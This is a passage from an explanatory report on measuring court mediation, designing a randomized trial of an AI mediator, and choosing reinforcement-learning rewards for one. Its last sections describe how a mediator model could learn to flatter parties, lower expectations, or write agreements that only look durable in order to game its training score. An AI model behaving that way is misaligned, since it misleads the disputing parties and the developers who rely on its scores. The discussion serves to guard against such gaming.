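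One objection is confidentiality, since people may speak less freely in mediation if they expect a court to record the details. Welsh proposes publishing only combined results that identify no one. This works well for settlement counts but is less reassuring for dollar amounts and demographics, because the court would still have to hold that information for each case, and a small court might have so few cases of one type that local people could guess whose they were. Small courts could reduce the risk of identification by publishing several years' figures together.

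The other objection to collecting this data is cost. Welsh points out that many courts buy their software from a few companies, which have said they are very willing to collect it. A field that a clerk fills in once is cheap. Illinois made counting easier by giving every eligible case an arbitration number when it was filed. Surveys and follow-up cost more because someone has to chase the people who don't reply.

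By 2021 courts had adopted only parts of this. The federal courts for the Northern and Central Districts of California reported everything on the basic list each year. Florida's state courts and the federal court for the Southern District of New York reported the first three items. In 2020 the National Center for State Courts and the Conference of State Court Administrators issued voluntary data standards that recommend recording the type of process, whether the court ordered it, its dates and its result.

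New York's state courts planned to collect more data as they began sending most civil cases to mediation or a similar process. The planned data included partial agreements, failures to appear, and litigants' ratings of whether the mediator listened and whether they found their own solutions. It did not include the number of eligible cases, and Welsh was unsure how much of the data the courts would publish.

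### A trial of an AI mediator

None of these measures shows what would have happened without the mediator. To find that out, researchers need to randomly assign some disputes to a group with no mediator. The main drawback is that some people go without a service that might have helped them. An operator could bias the result by dropping difficult cases after seeing which group they were in, or by giving the unmediated group a worse chat tool. Researchers should decide which disputes are eligible before assigning them, and give both groups the same chat tool, deadline and reminders.

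The number of disputes depends on the size of the effect. If p₁ is the agreement rate without the mediator and p₂ the rate with it, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from requiring 80% power, which means the trial would detect a real effect of this size four times in five. For a rise from 46% to 53%, roughly what Hale and Gratch observed, the formula gives about 800 disputes in each group. Their groups had 50 to 59.

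A trial with real disputes would need more, as these examples show:

| What the trial compares | No mediator | AI mediator | Disputes needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, if everyone offered the AI uses it | 46% | 53% | 800 |
| Agreement, if 60% of those offered the AI use it | 46% | 50.2% | 2,200 |
| Agreement that the parties have kept for six months | 27.6% | 31.8% | 1,850 |

The second row matters because researchers have to count every dispute in the group they assigned it to, including those where someone never logged in. Leaving them out would bring back the selection problem that random assignment removes. The third row assumes that everyone uses the AI and that the parties keep 60% of agreements in both groups. If researchers could learn the outcome in only 41% of disputes, as with the people in the Maryland study, they would need about 4,500 disputes in each group.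 People who answer may also differ from those who don't, so it would be better to ask at the start for permission to check payment and court records.

The trial could run as follows:

1. Both parties to a dispute agree to take part. An interviewer who is not involved in the mediation privately records their priorities and what each expects to happen without a deal.
2. A computer assigns the dispute at random to the AI mediator or to the same chat without one.
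3. Within a few days of the talks ending, everyone answers the Subjective Value Inventory, whether or not they settled. Those who settled also take a comprehension test.
4. After six months, the researchers ask each party whether the *other* side kept its promises and check the records. They also find out how the disputes that ended without a deal turned out, because many will have settled by then.
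5. Lawyers who don't know which group a dispute was in review a random sample of the agreements.

Before the trial starts, the researchers should fix a rule for scoring parties who walk away. A reasonable rule first gives each of them the value they had expected without a deal, instead of zero, and then replaces that estimate with what they received by month six, minus costs. If a tenant refuses $900, sues, and wins $1,500 at a cost of $200, she scores $1,300, so her refusal counts as a good decision. If her case is still open after six months, she keeps the estimate. The researchers should report each side's results separately, because in a dispute purely about money, any gain for one side beyond the saved costs is a loss for the other.

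Evaluators should name one main measure in advance. If a mediator has no effect and the trial tests six independent measures at the 5% threshold, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. A sensible main measure would be the share of disputes in which the parties reach a deal that leaves both sides better off than walking away, and keep it for six months.

A larger version of Hale and Gratch's laboratory experiment would be cheap. They paid each seller at most $6.50, so 1,600 sellers facing an AI buyer would cost up to $10,400 before the recruitment site's fees. That would show whether the AI raises the agreement rate, but not whether people keep their agreements, because the participants would have nothing to carry out afterwards. Real courts have enough disputes for a larger study, and the small claims service in England and Wales could handle even 9,000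 in about two months. But the rules require those parties to mediate, so the courts would have to exempt the comparison group.

### Which measures could train a mediator

Training a model by reinforcement learning requires a score for each conversation, soon after it ends and at low cost. The measures differ greatly in this respect:

| Measure | When the result arrives | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
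| Joint gains | When the talks end | Yes, if someone else records the priorities |
| Each side's gain over walking away | When the talks end | Yes, if someone else records the fallback first |
| Parties' ratings | Minutes to days later | Yes, but the model may learn to flatter or to lower expectations |
| Comprehension test | Minutes later | Yes, as a minimum standard |
| Expert review | Days to weeks later | Too expensive for every conversation |
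| Compliance | Months later | Too late for direct use |
| Random assignment | After hundreds of disputes | No, because it scores a mediator and not a conversation |

Each side's gain over walking away is probably the best measure to train a mediator on. In simulated disputes like those in *SoCRATES*, developers could calculate it from the parties' listed priorities and fallbacks, without asking an LLM judge to rate the conversation. They could reward the smaller of the two gains, so the model would get no credit for a deal that sacrifices one party. But the model would still be learning from simulated people, and with real people the score would depend on how honestly and accurately they described their alternatives.

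A comprehension test works better as a minimum standard than as a score to maximize. If developers kept rewarding higher scores, the model might learn to strip useful detail out of agreements. Under a minimum standard, it would get no extra reward for simplifying a deal that both sides already understand.

Developers could use compliance and expert review indirectly. They could collect a few thousand agreements, find out which ones lasted, and train a reward model to predict durability from the terms and the transcript. The model would make each prediction within seconds, but training the mediator heavily on these predictions could teach it to write agreements that only look durable. Developers would need to keep following up new agreements to check that the predictions still held.

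Developers should keep at least one measure out of training. Suppose they train on how much participants gain compared with walking away, and use six-month compliance only as a check. If the training score rises but compliance doesn't improve, the model may be gaming the score. If developers then use compliance rates to choose between versions of the mediator, compliance also becomes a target, though optimizing for it is slow because each comparison takes six months.
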